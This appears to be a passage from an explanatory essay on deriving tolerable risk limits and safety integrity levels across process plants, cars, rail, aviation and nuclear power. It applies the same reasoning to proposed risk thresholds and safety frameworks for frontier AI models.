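The consequence can be a fraction because analysts multiply the number of people by their vulnerability, the chance that an exposed person dies. In the example Torres-Echeverria summarises, vulnerability is 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material, 0.1 for a large one, 0.5 for a large release that is likely to catch fire or is highly toxic, and 1 for an explosion.

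The conditions for avoidance are strict. Something must alert the operator that the safety system has failed. There must be a separate way to shut the plant down or get everybody out. And the operator must have more than an hour to act, or a shorter time that is definitely enough.

A company adjusts the calibration factor, D, until the graph produces a tolerable residual risk. If the company makes its target ten times stricter, it divides D by ten. An event in the middle column then moves to the highest column, where the required SIL is one level higher.

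All this presupposes a target. Wass (2004), in *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511*, describes how an engineering company derived one from HSE's figures:

1. Wass starts from HSE's limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years and treats the risk as broadly acceptable below a hundredth of that frequency.
2. Wass aims for the middle of the region in between, which is 50 deaths once in 50,000 years.
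3. Accidents with fewer deaths may happen proportionately more often, so the whole site may have one single-death accident in 1,000 years.
4. Wass assumes that 100 different scenarios at the site could each kill one person. Each scenario therefore gets a hundredth of the allowance, or one death in 100,000 years.

The operator in case A can use this target for the shutdown device. Suppose one worker is within range of the reactor slightly less than 10% of the time, so about one overpressure in ten kills somebody.

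- Consequence: one person × a vulnerability of 1 = 1 death, in the range from 0.1 to 1.
- Occupancy: less than 10%, which counts as 0.1.
- Avoidance: the worker gets no warning of an explosion, so the chance of failing to avoid it is 1.
- Demand rate: one overpressure in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. If the company has set D at 0.1, this falls in the range from 0.01 to 0.1.

The formula for the box comes from Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, a set of university slides. They use the highest demand rate in the range, here 0.1:

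required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (occupancy × avoidance × demand rate) = 0.00001 ÷ (0.1 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.001

This is exactly on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Lundteigen and Rausand choose the stricter side in a similar case, which would mean SIL 3 here. The earlier calculation, which used no ranges, put the same target at 0.002, or SIL 2. The difference comes from rounding 0.05 up to 0.1. Torres-Echeverria notes that coarse methods tend to give higher SILs, and that one extra level can cost tens of thousands of dollars for each safety function.

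### How much the target matters

The assumption of 100 scenarios affects the result as much as anything the analyst learns about the reactor. With ten scenarios, each would be allowed one death in 10,000 years, and the required PFD in case A would be 0.01. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, protection against a furnace tube rupture might need SIL 1 if the site has only three potentially fatal hazards, but SIL 3 if it has 100. They add that a site with so many hazards should first reduce some of them at the source.

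A stricter target also reduces how much more the operator must spend under the ALARP rule. Wass calculates that a SIL 1 system on a scenario that just meets the 1-in-100,000 target leaves 0.0002 expected deaths over 20 years. At £10 million a life, the value he uses for high-hazard processes, it is worth spending only about £2,000 to remove the remaining risk. If the company had assumed ten scenarios, the figure would be £20,000.

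Foord and colleagues describe a gas compressor where an explosion could kill two people. With the other safeguards in place, the worst case was one explosion in 100 years. The study team chose a target of one in ten million years, so the remaining safety function needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.00001, at the most demanding end of SIL 4. Another example table in the paper allows an accident with up to three deaths about once in 330,000 years. With that target, the PFD would be 0.0003, well inside SIL 3.

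Such demanding results are unusual. Foord and colleagues report that on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a result of SIL 3 or 4 as a reason to question the plant's design.

A company that skips calibration may get inconsistent results. In *Inclusive and integrated risk assessment, risk management and SIF definition*, Clive de Salis, an engineer at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, checked a popular uncalibrated graph that appears in both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. He put conventional numbers on its branches and found that three paths with the same risk led to no SIL, SIL 1 and SIL 2. A path with a tenth of that risk also led to SIL 1. Changing the numbers did not help, because the fault is in the graph's structure.

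One refinery designed its own risk graph and uses it only to screen hazards and collect what the team knows. The frequency categories are one, three, ten and 30 years, plus "unknown or never experienced". These categories match the site's records, so somebody can check the team's guesses against them after the meeting.

The final figure comes from layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of each cause of an accident by the chance that every existing safeguard fails. Lundteigen and Rausand apply it to a turbine rotor that spins too fast and breaks its casing. Three causes would lead to deaths 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001 times a year, or 0.0021 in total. The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year, so a new safety function needs a PFD of about 0.005, which is SIL 2. Like risk graphs, LOPA does not account for a common cause that disables several safeguards.

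The results of a calibrated method still depend on who applies it. Pearce and colleagues cite research that found a second team would very likely reach different SILs for the same system. Wass warns that design teams overestimate how often their own precautions work, and that without an experienced risk assessor they cannot make realistic estimates for events rarer than about once in 33 years.

Norway's offshore industry avoids much of this argument. Its association publishes minimum SILs for common safety functions, calculated from field data, and the regulations refer to them as good practice. A company needs its own analysis only for functions not on the list.

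Process plants could calibrate the standard because the people an explosion can reach can mostly be counted, the operator is responsible for them, and a regulator had published a limit or accepted the industry's own. They also had failure records for pumps and valves. The operator in case A has all of this except a failure record for the agent. The developer in case B could not complete Wass's last step, which divides the limit by the number of scenarios, because nobody knows that number.

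### Cars: one table for the whole industry

Carmakers do not calibrate a graph for each factory or model. ISO 26262 contains a fixed table that assigns every hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The analyst rates three things:

- Severity runs from light injuries (S1) to injuries that are likely to be fatal (S3).
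- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from very rarely (E1) to more than 10% of driving time (E4).
- Controllability is whether people can still prevent the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers would manage it, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer.

For the highest severity, S3, the table reads:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4: over 10% of driving time | B | C | D |
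| E3: 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| E2: under 1% | QM | A | B |
| E1: very rare | QM | QM | A |

Each step down in severity lowers the ASIL by one level. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is the standard example of ASIL D, because it can kill, drivers brake all the time, and few of them could avoid a crash. A failed rear light is typically ASIL A.

Exposure and controllability roughly correspond to occupancy and avoidance in the risk graph. The frequency of the failure itself is not an input, because the ASIL determines how rare the failure must be. ISO 26262 suggests a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures an hour at ASIL D. If 30 million cars each drove an hour a day, that would allow about 110 such failures a year.

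A carmaker can dispute the ratings but cannot choose a more lenient table. The drawback of this uniformity is that ISO 26262 does not specify how many deaths are tolerable. It refers to risk that is unreasonable under society's moral concepts, which is no more precise than the "current values of society" in IEC 61508. The committee could settle on one table because cars are similar, decades of accident records show what injures people in them, manufacturers are liable for defects, and authorities approve vehicles and order recalls.

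The ratings in the table also depend on whether somebody can react. A potentially fatal steering fault in a common driving situation is rated ASIL B if 99% of drivers can correct it. In a car without a driver, the same fault may be uncontrollable, which would raise the rating to ASIL D.

### When nothing is broken

An automated car can hit a pedestrian even when every component works as designed, for example because low sun blinds its camera. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so ISO 21448 addresses these other hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The developer sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, changes the design to reduce the known hazardous ones, and uses road tests and simulation to search for unknown ones. The search ends when the developer can argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. The developer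 has to justify that criterion, and ISO 21448 has no counterpart to the ASIL table in ISO 26262. A separate cybersecurity standard covers deliberate attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components in vehicles. It adds requirements for training data, for the argument that a trained component is safe, and for monitoring after release. The component's safety requirements still come from the analysis of the whole vehicle, so ISO/PAS 8800 depends on a risk limit set outside the standard, as the others do.

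For driverless vehicles, the European Union's 2022 approval rules, Regulation 2022/1426, suggest a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The limit is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet the limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles.

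The regulation therefore also specifies what the vehicle must do. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. Manufacturers must add their own scenarios, covering faults and ordinary traffic hazards, and report on vehicles in service. The authority accepts the residual risk at approval, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

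This is the closest thing to a calibrated limit for an AI system, and it was possible because records of harm caused by human drivers already existed for comparison. A public language model is used for thousands of tasks for which nobody has recorded how often people come to harm without it.

### Machinery and rail

Machinery is perhaps the easiest case. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers first used risk graphs for machinery, and that some consider it the most suitable application. A press endangers mainly the person who operates it. ISO 13849-1 derives one of five performance levels from how severe the injury would be, how often the person is exposed and whether they could avoid it. IEC 62061 uses similar criteria to assign SIL 1, 2 or 3. Manufacturers are legally responsible, and they know what to look for from long experience with crushed hands and missing guards.

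Railway hazards are also well bounded, since trains stay on tracks, and an infrastructure manager or operator is responsible for them. Under the European rail standards, engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard and derive SILs for the functions that control it.

A sector standard can still mislead engineers. Fowler's criticism of rail and air traffic management comes from a 2015 study in which he used some simple principles from IEC 61508 as a benchmark for representative standards. He judged some of the standards "wholly inadequate" because they stressed reliability and neglected risk reduction.

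Suppose, for illustration, that without a warning system, aircraft in a region would come dangerously close 1,000 times a year. A warning system that never failed would resolve 950 of these conflicts and leave 50. If the equipment fails on one demand in 10,000, about 0.1 more conflicts a year go unresolved. Making the equipment ten times more reliable would resolve less than one extra conflict in ten years. A better warning method that could resolve 990 conflicts would resolve 40 more each year.

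Fowler's finding is about the method in these standards and does not show that trains or air traffic control are unsafe. He points out that chance prevents many collisions in aviation because aircraft can miss each other in three dimensions. Chance is less likely to prevent collisions between road or rail vehicles. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A content filter that is always online but recognises only half of all harmful requests is reliable, but it removes at most half of the risk.

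### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation set its limits on failure rates 16 years before IEC 61508 was published. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the severity of a failure determines how often it may happen. A failure that causes physical distress and possibly injuries to passengers is "major" and may occur on the order of 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. If a failure could seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, the limit is 10⁻⁷. For a catastrophic failure, which means at least two deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, the limit is 10⁻⁹.

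The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. Regulators started from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours at the time, with about a tenth of such accidents due to aircraft systems. They wanted aircraft systems to cause fewer than one accident in ten million flight hours. They assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur only once in a billion hours. Wass divided the allowance for a chemical site by 100 in the same way.

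In addition to its probability limit, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. When a system is too complex for testers to try every state, the manufacturer must follow a development process whose rigour depends on how severe a failure would be. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate probabilities for crew errors. Its definition of external events also excludes sabotage, so the limit hardly covers deliberate misuse. But the applicant must show compliance before the aircraft type can fly, and the FAA can refuse approval.

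The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying promptly in other accidents. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal comes to about 5 in ten million. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it from the failure rates of components. The Commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. Engineers can calculate the risk to people nearby because reactors have licensed operators and known sites, with a known population around each.

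### Why the limits cannot be compared directly

| Field | Limit | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major industrial sites (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 per year | Accidents at one site that kill 50 or more | Guideline |
| Civil aviation (FAA) | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | One catastrophic failure condition on one aircraft type | Guideline for showing compliance |
| Driverless vehicles (European Union) | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation | Deaths from all causes in operation | Indicative |
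| Nuclear power (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | About 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year | Prompt death of an average person near the plant | Policy goal |

Aviation's limit is stricter than the one for driverless vehicles, more lenient or about equal, depending on whether one counts failures, deaths or the risk to a passenger. The aviation figure is 100 times stricter, but it covers a single failure condition. An aircraft with 100 such conditions may have 10⁻⁷ accidents per flight hour. If each accident kills 150 people, that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, or 150 times the limit for driverless vehicles. The risk to each person on board is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about equal to that limit.

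The unit of time also affects how strict a limit is. Somebody who flies 100 hours a year at a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour has a yearly risk of one in 100,000. This is 20 times the nuclear goal, though passengers, unlike a reactor's neighbours, have chosen the risk. Limits per hour also allow more deaths as use grows. A million driverless vehicles that each run for an hour a day could cause about 36 deaths a year and still meet the European figure. A chemical site's limit does not rise when the site runs for longer.

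A developer who adopted one of these numbers would also have to adopt its unit, which is meant for aircraft, reactors or vehicles. If the developer of a public model used aviation's 10⁻⁹ as a limit per request, and users sent a billion requests a day, the limit would permit one catastrophe a day.

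## Risk limits proposed for frontier AI, and whether they must come first

Risk limits from other industries use units that do not suit a public model, so several groups of researchers have tried to design limits for frontier AI. They have worked out in some detail what a limit should specify, but have mostly left governments to set the number.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In 2023 Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, argued for explicit risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm an AI company will accept. Companies mostly adopted capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared the two and recommended using both. A risk threshold limits harm directly, but it depends on risk estimates, which are unreliable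 for frontier AI. Capabilities are easier to measure, but how much harm they cause also depends on how many people want to misuse them and how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues would use the risk threshold mainly to decide where the capability threshold belongs:

1. Define the risk threshold. It might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points.
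2. Trace how a capability could lead to that damage.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the company added safeguards.

They leave X and Y open. Until estimates improve, they also want the threshold to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeded the threshold might have to notify a regulator or run more thorough tests.

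One argument for risk thresholds is consistency. If a company sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology, it may accept far more risk in one field than in the other without noticing. Another argument is that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding that whatever it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of a scenario, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that nobody controls the final figure.

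The paper is most useful on what a limit has to specify before anyone can apply it:

- **Scenarios.** American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all of them together.
- **Period.** A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.
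- **Place.** The US nuclear goal for individuals covers people within a mile of the plant. A public model can contribute to harm anywhere.
- **Causes.** The limit might count harm by malicious users but leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI.
- **Baseline.** If the limit covers only the risk that AI adds, it should do so in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

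Regulators have set risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs and benefits. Copying gives a fairly clear limit for the risk to one person, since many regulators use one in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood that regulators accept ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, so a developer could justify limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators copied a risk-to-benefit ratio from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

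### Turning a limit into something measurable

A developer cannot read the yearly chance of a disaster off a test result. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose two kinds of indicator to connect the limit with things that a developer can measure. Their terms correspond roughly to those of IEC 61508:

| Term | Example | Nearest term in IEC 61508 |
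|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | A maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage | Tolerable risk |
| Key risk indicator | The model's score on a set of hacking tasks | Unprotected risk, which the score stands in for |
| Key control indicator | How many users a month get round the safeguards | Required reliability of the safeguards |

Any two of these determine the third. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs enough protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

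Experts have to judge how a score relates to a risk. For example, they might be asked, over several rounds, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Unlike most benchmarks, one made of such tasks would have a known meaning outside the laboratory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts put the yearly chance of a $500 million attack at 20% if the model has no safeguards. If the tolerance is 1%, and blocking attacks reduces the risk in proportion, the calculation is the same as for the shutdown device in case A:

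0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05

The safeguards may let through one attack in 20, where an attack counts once however many requests it takes. But if some of the experts say 2% and others 80%, the requirement could be anything from one attack in two to one in 80. The developer in case B has little evidence beyond these opinions, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks in this way is still difficult.

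Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release the model. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development has to stop until they can. They would have regulators set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do so, they say companies should state their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

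### A scale without a limit

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* offers a more detailed way to produce the estimates. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor core. The AI version is a spreadsheet workbook that takes assessors through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to other systems and the parts of society it could affect. For each scenario, they break the probability into steps, for example:

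P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(somebody misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if somebody misuses it)

Assessors choose a band for each probability, usually a factor of ten wide, because exact figures would suggest more knowledge than they have. If the probabilities of three steps could each fall anywhere in such a band, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000.

The severity scale has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Another table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. This table avoids the worst error of the IEC example matrix, which could rate a million deaths as negligible. In the AI version, a one-in-ten chance of one death (0.1 expected deaths) and a one-in-100-million chance of 3.5 million deaths (0.035 expected deaths) are both at level 4. The two expected values are reasonably close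 for such a coarse scale.

No likelihood level covers odds between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. Extending HSE's line gives a limit for human extinction of once in 800 billion years, which falls in this gap. The headline result is only the highest level of any single scenario, so ten scenarios at level 5 give the same result as one.

The unprotected agent in case A has a 0.5% chance of killing one person over one year, which would put it at level 3. The workbook does not specify whether level 3 is acceptable. Decision-makers are meant to compare its results with acceptance criteria from elsewhere.

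### What companies and regulators have adopted

Companies have not supplied those criteria either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI researchers first published in December 2025 and later revised, scores the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scores lowest at 8%. The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

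No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. Some did put numbers on severity. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that accepts a 1% yearly chance of such an event could use the same wording as one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance, although the second would need safeguards 10,000 times more effective.

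The overall scores deserve some caution because the criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a company that manages risk in another way loses points. SaferAI also contributed to G42's policy, which came third. The scores measure written commitments, which may be weaker or stronger than what a company does. The missing probabilities are better evidence, because anyone can check whether a policy includes a number. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague, since a precise commitment is easier to violate and California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy.

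*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far 166 experts agreed with 98 statements in autumn 2024. The 379 people invited came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues warn that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

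The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the Code requires developers to apply criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people bypass or disable. If the risk is still unacceptable after new safeguards, the developer should add more, halt deployment or recall the model. A developer that goes ahead must explain why in a report.

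Like IEC 61508, the Code requires a criterion but lets the developer choose it. It also allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", which makes the margin hard to check. If the limit is a 1% chance a year, a tenfold margin means the estimate must be below 0.1%, but no such calculation is possible for "moderate". *Open Problems* adds that companies' own thresholds often omit the margin.

### Should society set the limit first?

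Khlaaf and Myers West argue that safety methods can only work within a level of risk that society has accepted, and that AI companies have taken over setting that level because governments have not set it. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer and one of the founders of risk analysis. Starr thought technologists in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave the decision to others. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts made such decisions themselves.

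Starr also explained why a calculation cannot replace the decision. Disabling one person for a year and disabling 365 people for a day each both total 365 days of disability, but many people would consider the first outcome worse. Starr thought that military organisations and autocratic governments tend to consider only the total, while democracies also consider how severely each person is harmed. An engineer can calculate the total and the harm per person, but cannot measure how much weight each deserves.

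This is a strong argument about who should choose the limit, but a weaker one about when. The US nuclear safety goals date from 1986 and HSE's first tolerability figures from 1988, about 30 years after the first nuclear power stations opened. Aviation regulators needed accident records before they could set their limits. Starr himself, an engineer, studied existing risks and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, because people normally accept that much risk in everyday life.

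The IEC 61508 lifecycle also begins by defining the equipment, its boundary and its hazards, which analysts can do before anyone sets a tolerable risk. In 2022, Khlaaf and her colleagues at OpenAI analysed the hazards of Codex without a socially agreed risk limit. Hazard analysis helps people set a limit, since they can hardly decide which deaths to count before they know how the system might kill. But the limit has to be set before anyone judges the result. If the operator in case A first estimated 0.005 fatal accidents a year and then chose a limit, it could choose 0.006 to make the system pass.

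Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a limit for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI with the same error rate as people is equally safe. The objection matters less where the harm itself is recorded, as road deaths are.

### Provisional limits

If agreeing on a risk limit takes decades, somebody could set a temporary one. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, and Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their risk tolerances until regulators take over. This is easy for case A, since the operator can start with a limit of one fatal accident in 10,000 years and tighten it later.

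In case B the estimate will often be too vague to compare with the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, and credible experts disagree:

| Range of their estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | Over the limit, even according to the most optimistic expert |
| 0.01% to 0.5% | Within the limit, even according to the most pessimistic expert |
| 0.01% to 20% | Undecided |

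A provisional limit is therefore useful in the first two cases, even though nobody knows the exact risk. In the third, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the test from Edwards v National Coal Board, doubt would count against the developer. If the limit only informs the decision, as Koessler and colleagues prefer for now, the developer could go ahead after notifying somebody. The two rules give opposite results from the same limit and evidence, so a provisional limit should specify which one applies.

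A risk limit also needs protection from whoever finds it inconvenient. According to the SaferAI scoring, xAI dropped a commitment in August 2025 to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed several firm promises to things it "may" do. It gave no clear reason. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, it published a long explanation, which helps outsiders judge the change but does not prevent it.

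A numerical limit at least makes weakening visible. The American launch limit went from a total of 90 in a million (three times 30) to 100 in a million, an increase of about a tenth. When a company replaces "would" with "may", nobody can calculate how much more risk it has accepted. Requiring an outside body to approve any loosening would offer more protection than either visibility or an explanation.

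### The process without numbers

A developer could follow IEC 61508 in defining the system, looking for hazards, choosing safeguards and keeping the evidence, without stating a tolerable risk. This would already improve on current practice. In the SaferAI scoring, nine of the twelve companies got zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three got at most 10%. *Open Problems* reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems. None of these steps requires putting a number on risk. Mylius found a memory reset that nobody checked, for instance, without estimating how often it would fail.

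A developer runs into difficulty when it has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. Campos and colleagues point out that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies some level of accepted risk, but outsiders cannot tell what that level is.

A missing estimate can also become a reason to ignore a hazard. Cohere left radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its policy, saying that studies of their likelihood were not mature enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand that capability well enough. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an opinion piece published by MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to Anthropic's omission. They would accept it if Anthropic had shown that the risk was below some percentage, but they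 do not accept poor understanding of the risk as a reason.

Established industries can often do without a calculation because regulators and committees have already settled what counts as good practice, but no such practice exists for frontier AI. Without numbers, a developer can still find hazards, compare safeguards and reject a deployment for which it has no safeguard, but it cannot show that the remaining risk is low enough. In case A, the operator could not work out which SIL the shutdown device needs.

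### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Researchers at MIRI think that companies' policies imply far more confidence than anyone should have. They reviewed five policies, including versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated 2023 to 2025, and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities. They say a company should estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, fails to detect one, or has no adequate safeguard against it. They say the company should then add the risk that remains after all its safeguards, and stop if the total exceeds the expected benefit.

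A calculation with invented numbers shows why the first of these matters so much. Suppose the limit for a global catastrophe is one in a million a year, and a careful analysis of every known scenario gives one in ten million. There is also a 1% chance that the analysis missed a major route to catastrophe, which would have a likelihood of one in 1,000 a year:

0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The risk from the possible mistake is ten times the limit and 100 times the risk from all the known scenarios, so better safeguards against those scenarios would hardly change the total. To meet the limit, the developer would need to be about 99.9% sure that it had missed nothing of this size, and no test can provide that confidence.

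Collman and colleagues still want companies to publish numerical risk estimates, including one for unknown risks, and predict that honest estimates would be unacceptably high. Rogero is also one of the designers of the probabilistic risk assessment workbook. The two projects are compatible, since an estimate far too rough to prove a model safe may still be good enough to show that it is unsafe.

However, the same calculation can also favor the developer. A developer who put the chance of a missed catastrophe at one in a million would conclude that the model easily meets the limit, and no record of past cases could refute this. The MIRI piece states the belief that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding, but it does not derive this. Its argument therefore shows that a developer cannot demonstrate compliance with a very strict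 limit, not that the true risk exceeds the limit. Whether the developer may go ahead again depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, as anyone who claims a SIL does, the developer may not go ahead.

This problem is confined to rare and extreme events. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to give dangerously wrong doses in no more than one in 10,000 answers about medicines. By the 3/p rule, the model would have to answer 30,000 realistic questions in a row without a dangerous error, which is feasible if pharmacists or a reliable automatic check can grade the answers. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new version. A developer can therefore show that a public model meets some limits, even if it cannot prove that the model meets the limit on catastrophes.

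### Limits for a field of use and for a whole model

Industry-specific limits suit case A, because a limit for chemical plants covers everyone the reactor could kill. A medicines regulator could likewise set the limit on wrong doses.

In case B, such limits would leave two gaps. One is misuse. A medical limit for a chatbot covers harm to patients who receive bad advice, but not harm to the victims of a criminal who uses the same model to write malware. The criminal does not belong to any industry that could set a limit on his use of the model.

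The other gap is that separate limits for each field don't limit a model's total risk across fields. Suppose a model is used in 50 fields, and in each it has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing an accident that kills ten people. This is on the line derived from HSE's criterion for industrial sites, F × N = 0.01, so each regulator might accept it. Across all 50 fields, there would be one such accident every 20 years on average, which is 50 times as many as the line would allow for the model as a whole.

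The accidents might also happen at once. If a faulty update causes all of them, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of killing 500 people, whereas the same line would allow such an event only once in 50,000 years. None of the 50 regulators would notice the difference, because the figure for each field stays the same.

A limit on the model's total risk would cover both gaps. Campos and colleagues describe the risk tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A developer with a budget of a 1% chance per year of a disaster of a certain size might assign 0.4% to cyberattacks, 0.3% to biological weapons and 0.1% to every other risk it has thought of, and keep 0.2% for risks it has missed. Wass's method requires knowing the number of scenarios, but the reserve lets the developer divide the budget without that number. The size of the reserve is a guess, though, and for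 extreme events it may need to be most of the budget.

Adding up different kinds of harm is harder still, as *Open Problems* explains, because deaths, financial losses and violations of rights have no common unit. Some industries accept a higher risk in one place if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. For a public model, this could mean accepting more deaths from weapons in exchange for fewer deaths from medical errors, although the victims would be different people. *Open Problems* does not settle whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

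Under IEC 61508, safeguards have to reduce the risk of each hazardous event to a tolerable level. The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as AI in certain medical devices. Koessler and colleagues note that it requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. Both requirements would also suit a public model, with limits for particular fields and hazards and another for the total risk.

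A limit on each model would still let a developer add risk with every release, so the limit should cover all the models that the developer runs in a given year. The total risk also depends on the number of developers. If ten developers each keep their yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe to one in 1,000, the public faces a yearly chance of about one in 100. No developer can control that total, so a government, or several together, would have to set a limit on it and divide that limit among the developers.
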